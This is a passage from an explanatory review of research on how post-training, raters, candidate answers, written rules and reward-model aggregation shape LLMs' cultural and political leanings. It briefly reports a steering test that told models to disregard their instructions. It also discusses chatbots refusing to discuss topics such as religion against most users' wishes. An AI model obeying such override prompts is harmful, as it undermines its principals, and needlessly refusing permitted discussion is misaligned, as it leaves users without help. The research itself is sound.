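Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, looked at this default more broadly. They wrote 1,320 questions that could apply anywhere, such as "What values shape family life?", and translated them into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680 questions. They told eight models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves. Another model then identified the countries in each answer, and was right on 98% of a sample of 264.

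The models mostly chose countries where the language of the prompt is official. GPT-4o-mini did so 78% of the time and Command R 43%. Among other countries, Japan was the most common choice for five of the eight models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for the remaining model. In English, the models referred to Japan 27 times per 100 questions, almost as often as to all countries where English is official combined (31).

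Choosing Japan as an example is different from holding Japanese values. A model could describe Japanese funerals whenever it was free to choose a country and still console everyone the way an American would. Someone asked to describe traditional dances "somewhere" may pick Japan because its traditions are famous, and the results by topic fit this explanation. Japan dominated the answers to questions about food, arts and beliefs, but it ranked below the United States on economics and came third or fourth on politics and history.

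Other ways of looking for a default culture give different results:

- For *DiSCo* (2026), six models chose among 12 cultures with no information about the user. The United Kingdom and the United States together received about 35% of the choices, twice what an even split would give them.
- For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), researchers measured how often a model changed its answer about a subjective concept after the user said where they were from. If a model already answers as though the user were American, saying "I am from the US" should change little. But the United States was never the country that produced the least change, though the estimates were imprecise.

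A model can have one cultural default for its examples, another for its opinions and perhaps a third for its tone, so the phrase "the model's default culture" is too vague to guide a developer.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared eight pretrained models with their post-trained versions, in English only. They scored how evenly each model spread its references among countries, with 1 being perfectly even. After post-training, the score fell in seven of the eight models, for example from 0.78 to 0.66 in Llama-3.1-8B. References shifted toward Japan and the United States, although most models also named more countries than before.

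For the OLMo models, whose developers publish intermediate versions, most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OLMo-2-32B fell from 0.77 to 0.65 at that stage and recovered to 0.71 in later training. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different measure. Four pretrained models had slight preferences between cultures, scoring 0.51 to 0.55, and their instruction-tuned versions had stronger ones, scoring 0.60 to 0.74.

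These comparisons are hard to make without also changing the task. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues had to give the pretrained models sentences to complete instead of questions, so some of the difference may come from that change. To separate the effects of training data from those of the training method, researchers need to run the training themselves.

### When a model acquires its stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions of four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families during training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. The model wrote five replies to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities over a topic's 50 questions to get the model's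 position on it. In a check of 100 replies, GPT-4o's classifications agreed with human judgement 92% of the time.

The SFT experiments used two popular datasets, neither of which was designed to teach values. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, while Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of replying neutrally about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability had essentially peaked after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly changed the probability of a neutral reply but raised the probability of a reply supporting immigration by 15 points.

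The models were copying the stances in their training examples. Bhatia and colleagues classified the relevant items in each dataset and found that 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat items, however, 62% were refusals of some kind, and only 38% discussed the question in a balanced way. A model trained on them learns mostly to avoid the subject, which falls well short of Overton pluralism.

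Next they trained the models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO is the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting version, and it stops widening the preferred answer's lead once that lead reaches a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage changed the models' positions very little. Their conclusion fits the abortion results well, since no stance moved by more than 13 points on UltraFeedback. It fits the climate change results less well, since support for action rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

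They suggest this is because these datasets have a small "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same position. DPO and reward models learn only from the difference between two answers. If both answers welcome immigration and the preferred one is better organised, the model learns to be better organised. A dataset can therefore contain plenty of cultural material without teaching the model which position to take. UltraFeedback is also the preference set in which Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 18% of the prompts.

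Bhatia and colleagues tested the explanation by creating pairs with a large value gap. They had a language model write one supportive and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. The supportive reply was always preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing reply was always preferred in the other. The table gives the results on immigration for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat, in percentage points.

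| Algorithm | Change in support when data favours support | Change in opposition when data favours opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +8 |
| DPO | +53 | +46 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 |

With DPO, preference data can clearly change a model's position if the answers differ in the right way. PPO had little effect here partly because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. So the finding that SFT sets a model's values is specific to common datasets and settings. A developer who wants preference training to change how a chatbot speaks about faith would have to show raters candidate answers that differ in how they treat faith.

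The experiments used small models and mostly political topics. But Engels and colleagues, in a 2026 report cited by Bhatia and colleagues, also traced the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models mainly to SFT, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to small models.

### How fine-tuning exaggerates an imbalance

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides their stances. To isolate the effect of the mixture of opinions, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built their own training data in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used questions from OpinionQA and compared two groups of Americans at a time, divided by political party, education or religion. Extending their results to national cultures is an inference, because groups from different countries may also differ in language and background knowledge, which these experiments did not vary.

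For each pair of groups, Liu and colleagues kept only the questions on which the groups' most common answers differed, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They wrote 25 rewordings of each training question and attached one of the two groups' answers. They made 11 versions of the training data, with the first group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Every example gives a group's majority answer, so the training data leave out disagreement within each group.

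They trained three pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths. All began with SFT, and some continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and training strengthens those that score above the average for the set.

Liu and colleagues summarise a model's leaning with an agreement score:

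agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and second group's majority answer. Answers that match neither group don't count. If p is the first group's share of the training data, the amplification score is

agreement − p, when p is above 0.5
p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

In both cases, a positive score means the model leans further toward the larger group than its training data did. Suppose 70% of the training examples give Democrats' answers. The model is then tested on 100 questions and gives the Democrats' answer to 84, the Republicans' to 14 and another answer to 2. Its agreement score is 84/98, or about 0.86, and its amplification score is about 0.16.

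Recording only a model's top answer could produce this result artificially. A model that gave the Democrats' answer a 70% probability on every question would match the data perfectly but would have an agreement score of 1. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the models' full probabilities, and the amplification remained. It also remained when they changed the prompt or added ordinary task data to dilute the opinions.

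All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data had covered in different wording. They amplified it strongly after SFT alone and when training ended with DPO. The effect was weaker on the two paths that ended with GRPO, and weakest when DPO came before GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from.

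The models also leaned toward the larger group on questions that the training data hadn't covered, but less strongly. Amplification scores on those questions were negative on average, so the models didn't exaggerate the lean there. Amplification also shrank when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and agreement then followed the training mixture fairly closely. Many current chatbots reason before they answer, so the direct-answer results may overstate the problem for them.

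Even so, representative examples may not produce a representative model. SFT could exaggerate a 70–30 split among the example condolences, much as RLHF can exaggerate one among raters. Training on one country's data can similarly narrow the range of opinions a model expresses.

### Undoing a lean, and passing it on

A developer who finds such a lean may try to train it away. Liu and colleagues tested this with 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats after SFT ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. They trained each version further on various mixtures of opinion and looked for the mixture that brought agreement back to 0.5.

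| Training path | How much it exaggerates an imbalance | What it takes to remove an existing lean |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT again | Strongly (after one round) | A roughly balanced mixture, whatever the starting point |
| SFT, then DPO | Strongly | A clear majority of opposing opinions if the lean is extreme |
| SFT, then GRPO | Weakly | Much the same as DPO, but fails in the most extreme case |
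| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | Strongly | Harder, and impossible from some starting points |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | Most weakly | Hardest, and impossible from some starting points |

Adding balanced preference data can therefore fail to correct the bias. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models little. More SFT works better, but it also exaggerates any imbalance in the new data, so the developer has to balance that data carefully.

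Models with the same balanced survey score can also differ in how easily a user's prompt steers them, depending on their earlier training. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard their instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had been neutral after both stages changed their answers to 58% of the relevant questions, while those that had leaned Republican after the first stage and become neutral after the second changed only 7%.

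Leanings can also spread from one model to another. Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues made pairs of teachers that leaned toward opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, one of them school mathematics. They then trained students from three model families on those answers, with no opinion questions included. In every combination, the student whose teacher leaned toward the first group agreed with that group more than the other student did. The effect was strongest for the religious groups.

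Answer format doesn't explain why the model's leanings were passed on, because it happened with both multiple-choice answers and written solutions to mathematics problems. If a company trains a Portuguese chatbot on text from an American model, even worked arithmetic may carry some of that model's leanings, and a search of the training data for cultural content would not find them.

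## How cultural bias enters through raters, candidate answers and written rules

Developers can use preference training to try to correct a cultural bias that a model learned from text. For example, to make a chatbot more likely to mention faith to grieving users, a company would need raters who welcome such replies, candidate answers that include some, and a content policy that permits them. If any of these is missing, the preference data will look much the same as if nobody wanted religious replies.

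### Who rates the answers

Very few people provided the ratings used to train early chatbots. OpenAI used 40 contractors. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset came from 115 people, and 28 of them made most of the comparisons, according to Zhang and colleagues. Even a random sample of 28 people from a whole country would have a 24% chance of including no one from a religious minority that made up 5% of the population.

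It is hard to say who the raters are now. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Qwen. The companies mostly explained how raters compare answers. They said much less about how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the results, and the recent documents were the least informative.

Selection can narrow the pool of raters further, because a test that removes careless people can also remove careful people with different values. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that OpenAI generally turned down applicants for the InstructGPT project who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. If 40% of such a test concerned sensitive subjects, an applicant who agreed with the researchers on only a third of those questions, but on everything else, would score 73%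 and probably fail.

In its early project, by contrast, Anthropic let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. This left more room for raters' own views, but this selection probably favoured educated people who write fluent English.

Coyne argues that companies are often unclear about what they want from raters. A company may want raters to apply its own judgement to more cases, to provide evidence (about facts or about what a population thinks), or to make decisions on the public's behalf. Each aim calls for different raters and instructions. The questions in the last column adapt Coyne's examples to a condolence that includes a prayer.

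| What the company wants | Whom it should recruit | What it might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement, applied to more cases | People who agree with its researchers | Does this reply fit our policy? |
| Evidence of what a population thinks | A representative sample, or people who know the population well | Would most people in your town welcome this reply? |
| A decision on the public's behalf | A random, representative sample | Should the chatbot be able to pray with users? |

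A devout rater in a secular city could answer no to the first two questions and yes to the third. OpenAI told its raters to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose standard to apply. Coyne suggests that vague instructions like this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. If so, some disagreements that appear to be about values arise because raters interpret the task differently.

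Newer projects are more explicit about whose views they want, but they ask for different things. Zhang and colleagues told the raters for their dataset to rely only on their own opinions. Agarwal and colleagues asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) asked 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for both kinds of judgement, so researchers can see where people's own views differ from what they think their community believes.

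Small rater pools are still common in specialised work. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multicultural safety benchmark, used 12 raters for India, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. If one of four raters changes their answer, the group's result moves by 25 percentage points.

Raters' working conditions might also affect their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress, perhaps from also labelling disturbing material, may change which answers raters prefer. They propose a way to test this but have no data yet. Averaging more ratings wouldn't remove a shift that most raters shared. If the effect exists and a company sends its most distressing work to one country, the resulting difference in ratings could easily be mistaken for a cultural one.

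### What PRISM changed

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, wanted to record who prefers what. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then talked with chatbots about subjects they chose themselves. Kirk and colleagues asked for a mixture of conversations about personal values, controversial subjects and anything at all. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidance on what made a reply good.

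Each rating links to an anonymised profile, so other researchers can check which kinds of people liked which replies. Some of the disagreement was clearly about the replies rather than the choice of subject. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists but preferred different replies.

PRISM's participants are much more varied than earlier raters, but still far from representative of the world's population. Prolific could match participants to census figures only in the United Kingdom and the United States, and each of those samples needed at least 300 people. As a result, the two countries supplied more than 40% of the participants, and more than 65% of all participants were white, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Everyone spoke English, and only 1% of the comparisons were in another language. A Brazilian who is paid £9 an hour to discuss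 religion in English on Prolific may have rather different views from most Brazilians.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Compared with their overall rankings, one Llama model was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

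Kirk and colleagues then simulated groups of 100 Americans each choosing one model for everybody. On average, the models chosen by all-white groups suited the whole population better than those chosen by representative groups, but they suited non-white people worse. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have no reason to fix its rater pool.

### Whether neutral conversations carry raters' opinions

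Raters might influence a model's opinions even when they rate answers about recipes or travel. Liu and colleagues found that one model's leanings could transfer to another through worked arithmetic. Researchers at Stanford University looked for a human equivalent, which they call subliminal preference transfer. They tested whether a model would adopt a country's opinions after training only on that country's preferences in neutral conversations.

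The researchers took PRISM conversations in which participants could discuss anything, leaving out those about values or controversies. For each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, they collected about 600 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on each country's pairs. Then they compared each copy's answers to questions from GlobalOpinionQA with the answers of people in all four countries.

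Each copy's score was its similarity to its own country, where 1 is a perfect match, minus its average similarity to the other three. The scores were +0.022 for the American copy, +0.021 for the British, −0.016 for the Mexican and −0.033 for the Chilean. None was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Even the pattern of pluses and minuses could arise without any transfer, because all four copies resembled Americans and Britons a little more than Chileans and Mexicans. Suppose the copies were identical, and each scored 0.74 for the United States and for Britain, and 0.71 for Chile and for Mexico. The American copy's advantage would be 0.74 − (0.74 + 0.71 + 0.71) / 3 = +0.02, and the Chilean copy's would be −0.02.

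The researchers found slight differences in style. In 290 replies to neutral prompts, the American copy used more colons and the British copy more question marks, but neither difference exceeded 0.27 standard deviations. Only three of the 22 features they measured differed reliably. A classifier using all 22 features correctly identified which copy wrote a reply 52.7% of the time. Always guessing "American" would have been right for 51.7% of replies, because the American copy wrote 150 of the 290.

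This is weak evidence against subliminal transfer in general. The model was tiny, there were only 600 pairs, and the comparisons with Chile and Mexico used just 200 to 500 questions each. We would also expect less transfer from raters than from another model, because a teacher model writes every word its student learns from, whereas raters only choose between replies a model has already written.

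### What the candidate answers leave out

Zhang and colleagues studied how much this restricts what raters can express. They first ran a pilot in which about 200 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India judged chatbot replies and wrote their own. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions (traditional to secular-rational, and survival to self-expression) best distinguished people's preferences.

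The main survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Each came with four replies: two from opposite ends of a value dimension, a balanced one, and the ordinary reply of Llama-3.3-70B. About 70% of the sets of replies used the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned individualism or gender roles. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country to match that country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person chose a favourite reply for each of 20 prompts.

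Zhang and colleagues scored a choice as 1 if the reply was secular-rational, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional, then averaged each person's scores. They scored self-expression and survival replies the same way. To put models on the same scales, they had 21 models answer the prompts freely, 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged each answer against the balanced reply. GPT-4o matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

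In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression sides of the two scales. But 59% of people preferred replies that were more traditional than the most traditional model's, or more survival-oriented than the most survival-oriented model's. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many different models produce much the same results.

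The 41% doesn't show that most people dislike what chatbots usually write, because Zhang and colleagues left out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary reply. They did so because that reply usually leaned the same way as one of the others, giving that side two of the four options. People chose the ordinary reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% by chance. Including those choices moved people's scores toward self-expression, though they remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

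The survey probably also exaggerates how much people differ. If the relevant prompts were evenly divided, each person saw about seven per dimension. If we exclude choices of Llama's ordinary reply, a typical score rests on only three to five choices, so scores would vary a lot by chance even among people with identical preferences. But chance can't explain why 21 models all lean the same way.

Differences between the five countries were small on both scales. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday matters, while the original dimensions came from questions about God, abortion and national pride. A company therefore can't assume that a country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map predicts how its people want help with a wedding toast. However, the countries differed considerably in how often people chose Llama's ordinary reply, so people may disagree across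 countries about something the two scales miss, such as style. Translation quality could also explain this difference.

The models were less uniform in other languages, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B was prompted to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, it wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English but emphasized in Hindi that Wikipedia is free and saves time.

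### Why more randomness doesn't help

Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. They can raise its temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely to appear, but Zhang and colleagues found that this didn't reliably produce answers with a wider range of values. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at a temperature of 1, the replies varied in wording but showed nearly the same attitude to procrastination. Every reply began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

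Across the models, a set of four such replies included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time, and at least one survival-oriented reply 30% of the time. If p is the chance that any one reply is traditional, and the replies are independent,

chance of at least one in four = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

Setting this to 15% gives a p of about 4%. If p were the same for every prompt, a developer would need to show raters 23 replies to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

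Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked a single model to write all four replies in one output and to make them "represent diverse values". The model writes each reply as a continuation of the earlier ones, so it can avoid repeating the same approach. With this instruction, GPT-4o agreed to chat in one reply to the procrastinator and recommended starting the task for just five minutes in another.

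This raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply from 30% to 53%. If p was really 4%, spreading the same replies more evenly across sets of four could put a traditional reply in at most 16% of sets, so the instruction must also have made traditional replies more common overall.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the new candidates improved training by creating three versions of the replies to PRISM's opening prompts. GPT-4o simulated a rater who always preferred one end of a value dimension. They trained models on GPT-4o's choices, then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with those of the original model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and DPO, where 50% means no improvement.

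| Value that GPT-4o preferred | Independent replies from one model | Independent replies from 21 models | Negatively correlated replies from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Adding 20 more models made little difference because their replies expressed similar values. The results fit Bhatia and colleagues' findings on preferred and rejected answers that take the same position. The method didn't always help, though. Putting ten examples of preferred replies in the prompt, without any training, made the smaller model less survival-oriented.

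GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent preference from these candidates, but not that people with traditional values would like its replies. Model-written replies meant to represent traditional values could be caricatures. If all the traditional candidates are, devout raters may reject them, and the preference data would then suggest that these raters want secular replies.

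### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three negatively correlated replies and one ordinary one. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same question. Raters also explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons.

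These raters are separate from the 15,000 people in the survey and much less representative. They all needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company that managed them checked their explanations in English. In India, 69% were men and about 82% had at least a degree. People over 55 often had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education.

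### Rules that no rater chose

Companies also decide some matters in writing before any rater sees an answer. Chalkidis found that all six model families were meant to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but the documents often left unclear who had chosen these aims and rarely explained which should take priority when they conflict. Someone at the company has to decide, for example, whether a chatbot should comfort a mourner who asks if their mother is in heaven, say that nobody knows, or ask what they believe. People in different religious communities would decide this differently.

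Written rules matter more when AI models replace human raters. In constitutional AI, designers write a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge candidate answers. Coyne observes that the principles contain the designers' preferences, while the model's interpretation of them comes from its training text. Cultural bias can enter at both points. If a principle requires respect for the user's beliefs, the model still has to judge whether an unrequested prayer is respectful, and it may have learned the answer mostly from American websites. Some developers have let members of the public choose the principles. This changes whose preferences the principles contain, but the model still interprets them.

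Rules can also remove subjects from the data. When Zhang and colleagues had a model write prompts for Community Alignment, they told it to avoid subjects such as emotional health, politics and human rights. This is understandable in a public dataset, and raters could still raise these subjects in their own prompts. But the prompts with at least ten raters each, which are the most useful for measuring disagreement, leave out several subjects on which people disagree most.

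Companies sometimes have good reasons to overrule raters, since a popular answer can be dangerous, but they should say so when they do. PRISM's participants scored replies that disclaimed personal opinions lower, and refusals lower still. A chatbot's refusal to discuss religion may therefore reflect its maker's policy and go against the wishes of most users. Coyne warns that a company could control such behaviour but present it as the public's choice, and so avoid some of the blame when it causes harm.

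### When a government sets the default

A government can require positions that neither the company nor the population chose. Companies in China must follow content regulations, some of which cover political subjects. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) tested how this might affect current models. Ozerov's team at Vals AI, a model evaluation company, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China and scored the answers from −1 to +1. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, sided with government authority, or described the government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards, so zero on this scale is not culturally neutral.

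The Chinese models handled political questions differently from one another. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described extensive documentation. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed the government's position, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed most of the bias.

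Most models, including American ones, gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English. Chinese regulation probably doesn't explain this in the American models, which may have learned from Chinese-language text that the state had already shaped. Ozerov cites research by Waight and colleagues, which found that models tend to be more favourable to countries with little press freedom when asked in those countries' languages. The difference between languages was much larger in the Chinese models. Regulation or their developers' choice of training data could be the reason, and testing finished models can't separate the two.

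The stated setting and the answer format also affected the answers. Chinese models generally became less pro-China when told that a US company was using them. Requiring yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially, and more models then reasoned about which answer was expected.

None of these scores measures how well a model represents Chinese people. A model can repeat the government's position on Taiwan and still answer questions about family or work much as an American would. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found American values in Chinese models. Finding out what Chinese users want would require surveying them, and some might be reluctant to answer political questions frankly. Training a model to agree with the government less would make it more representative only if the public also agreed less.

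State positions can also reach people who never ask about politics. Ozerov found that models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, used official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China in some routine tasks. People will probably read a chatbot's answer about Taiwan's status critically, but they may not notice how the island is labelled when they ask for a map or a list of sales regions.

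## How reward models combine people who disagree

Even when they have varied raters and a good range of candidate answers, developers normally train one reward model on everyone's choices. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so training it on people who disagree amounts to holding a vote among them, though few developers say which voting rule they use.

### How 59% becomes 97%

Suppose raters compare two condolences, X, which is secular, and Y, which includes a prayer. Group A supplies 70% of the ratings and prefers X 80% of the time. Group B supplies the other 30% and prefers X only 10% of the time. In the combined data, X wins

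0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

of the comparisons. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model learns exactly this kind of weighted average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(0.59 / 0.41), or 0.36. Neither group holds that view. Trained on group A alone, the reward model would put X ahead by 1.39, and trained on group B alone it would put X behind by 2.20.

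In RLHF's exact solution, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is its score and β the weight of the drift penalty. If the original model wrote X and Y equally often, the starting probabilities cancel:

P(X) / P(Y) = exp(0.364 / β) = (0.59 / 0.41)^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, the ratio is about 38 to 1, so the model writes X 97% of the time. The table shows other values of β and how often a member of each group would get the reply they prefer.

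| Penalty weight β | Model writes X | Group A gets its preference | Group B gets its preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 55% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 78% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 80% | 10% |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the share of all raters who get what they prefer from 52% to 59%, but lowers the share in group B. Engineers choose β to limit drift, so they may decide how often a minority gets what it prefers without having thought about it.

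At β = 1, the model behaves as if it drew a rater at random and gave that rater's answer. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for models that choose between two answers in proportion to the learned preferences.

A high β doesn't always help minorities, because it keeps the trained model close to the original model's behaviour. Suppose 59% of the ratings favoured the prayer, but the original model wrote a prayer only 4% of the time. The trained model would write one 6% of the time at β = 1 and 61% of the time at β = 0.1.

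The result also depends on who does the rating, and a small change in recruitment can reverse the chatbot's usual answer. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the model writes X 69% of the time when group A supplies 60% of the ratings, but only 35% of the time when that share is 55%.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the gap between a group's ideal model and the pooled one has a lower bound, which rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. They tested this with GPT-4 playing two groups of raters with opposing tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, below the 50% expected by chance.

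### Why choices hide how much people care

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot for school leavers that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users are well off and would rather read about something else, so training on their ratings leads the chatbot to leave the grant out. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance, and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, but 80% of users would vote to leave it out.

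A single rater's choices carry some information about how strongly that person feels. Someone who only slightly prefers X will sometimes pick Y, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns that inconsistency into a small difference in scores. With many raters, a 60–40 split could mean that everyone slightly prefers X, or that 60% are certain X is better and 40% are certain Y is, and the reward model can't distinguish these cases.

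Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the highest average value. They also show that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons does rank answers by average value if people's opinions vary by the same amount and in the same way for every answer. The ranking can go wrong when some answers divide people more than others, as a prayer probably would. An advantage of ignoring how strongly people feel is that a few fanatics can't outweigh everyone else.

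### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues' main theorem identifies the rule that standard preference learning uses. The reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting method in which candidates earn points for every rival a voter places below them. For an answer a, it is

BC(a) = average over answers b of P(a preferred to b)

One answer gets a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. This theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any set of scores, and raters who see every pair of answers equally often.

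With three answers, this can make the majority's favourite lose. Suppose raters compare a secular reply, a short prayer and a long sermon, and 60% of them rank the answers in that order. The other 40% put the short prayer first, then the sermon, then the secular reply.

| Reply | Against the secular reply | Against the short prayer | Against the sermon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
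| Short prayer | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Sermon | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The secular reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but the short prayer has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to the sermon. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures gives the short prayer a score about 0.3 higher than the secular reply's. At β = 0.1, with equal starting probabilities, the chatbot would write the short prayer about 95% of the time. Without the sermon, the secular reply would have won. Including a reply that almost nobody wants can therefore change which of the other replies the chatbot learns to give.

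Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the sermon to the short prayer, the prayer's average would drop to 40% and the secular reply would win. Wojtowicz and colleagues find no incentive to lie when each rater's choices are consistent and the model reproduces how often raters chose each answer. One vote then shifts the model's behaviour slightly in the direction the rater wants. The incentive appears when training pushes the model toward whichever answer scores highest, because a few false votes can then change the winner.

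### How much average satisfaction pooling can lose

A developer might accept that some groups lose out if people were at least as satisfied as possible on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that RLHF doesn't guarantee this either. They measure the loss by what they call distortion:

distortion = best achievable average value / average value of the trained model's answers

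Gölz and colleagues look for the worst case across all possible populations. Each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and a number k sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight. At k = 5, people choose an answer worth 0.2 more to them 73% of the time, and one worth a full point more 99% of the time.

If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

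(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is about 2.5 at k = 5. In the worst case, then, people get about 39% of the average value they could have had. Some loss is unavoidable because votes don't increase in proportion to how much people care. RLHF with no limit on drift has a weaker guarantee, the square of that figure, or about 6.4.

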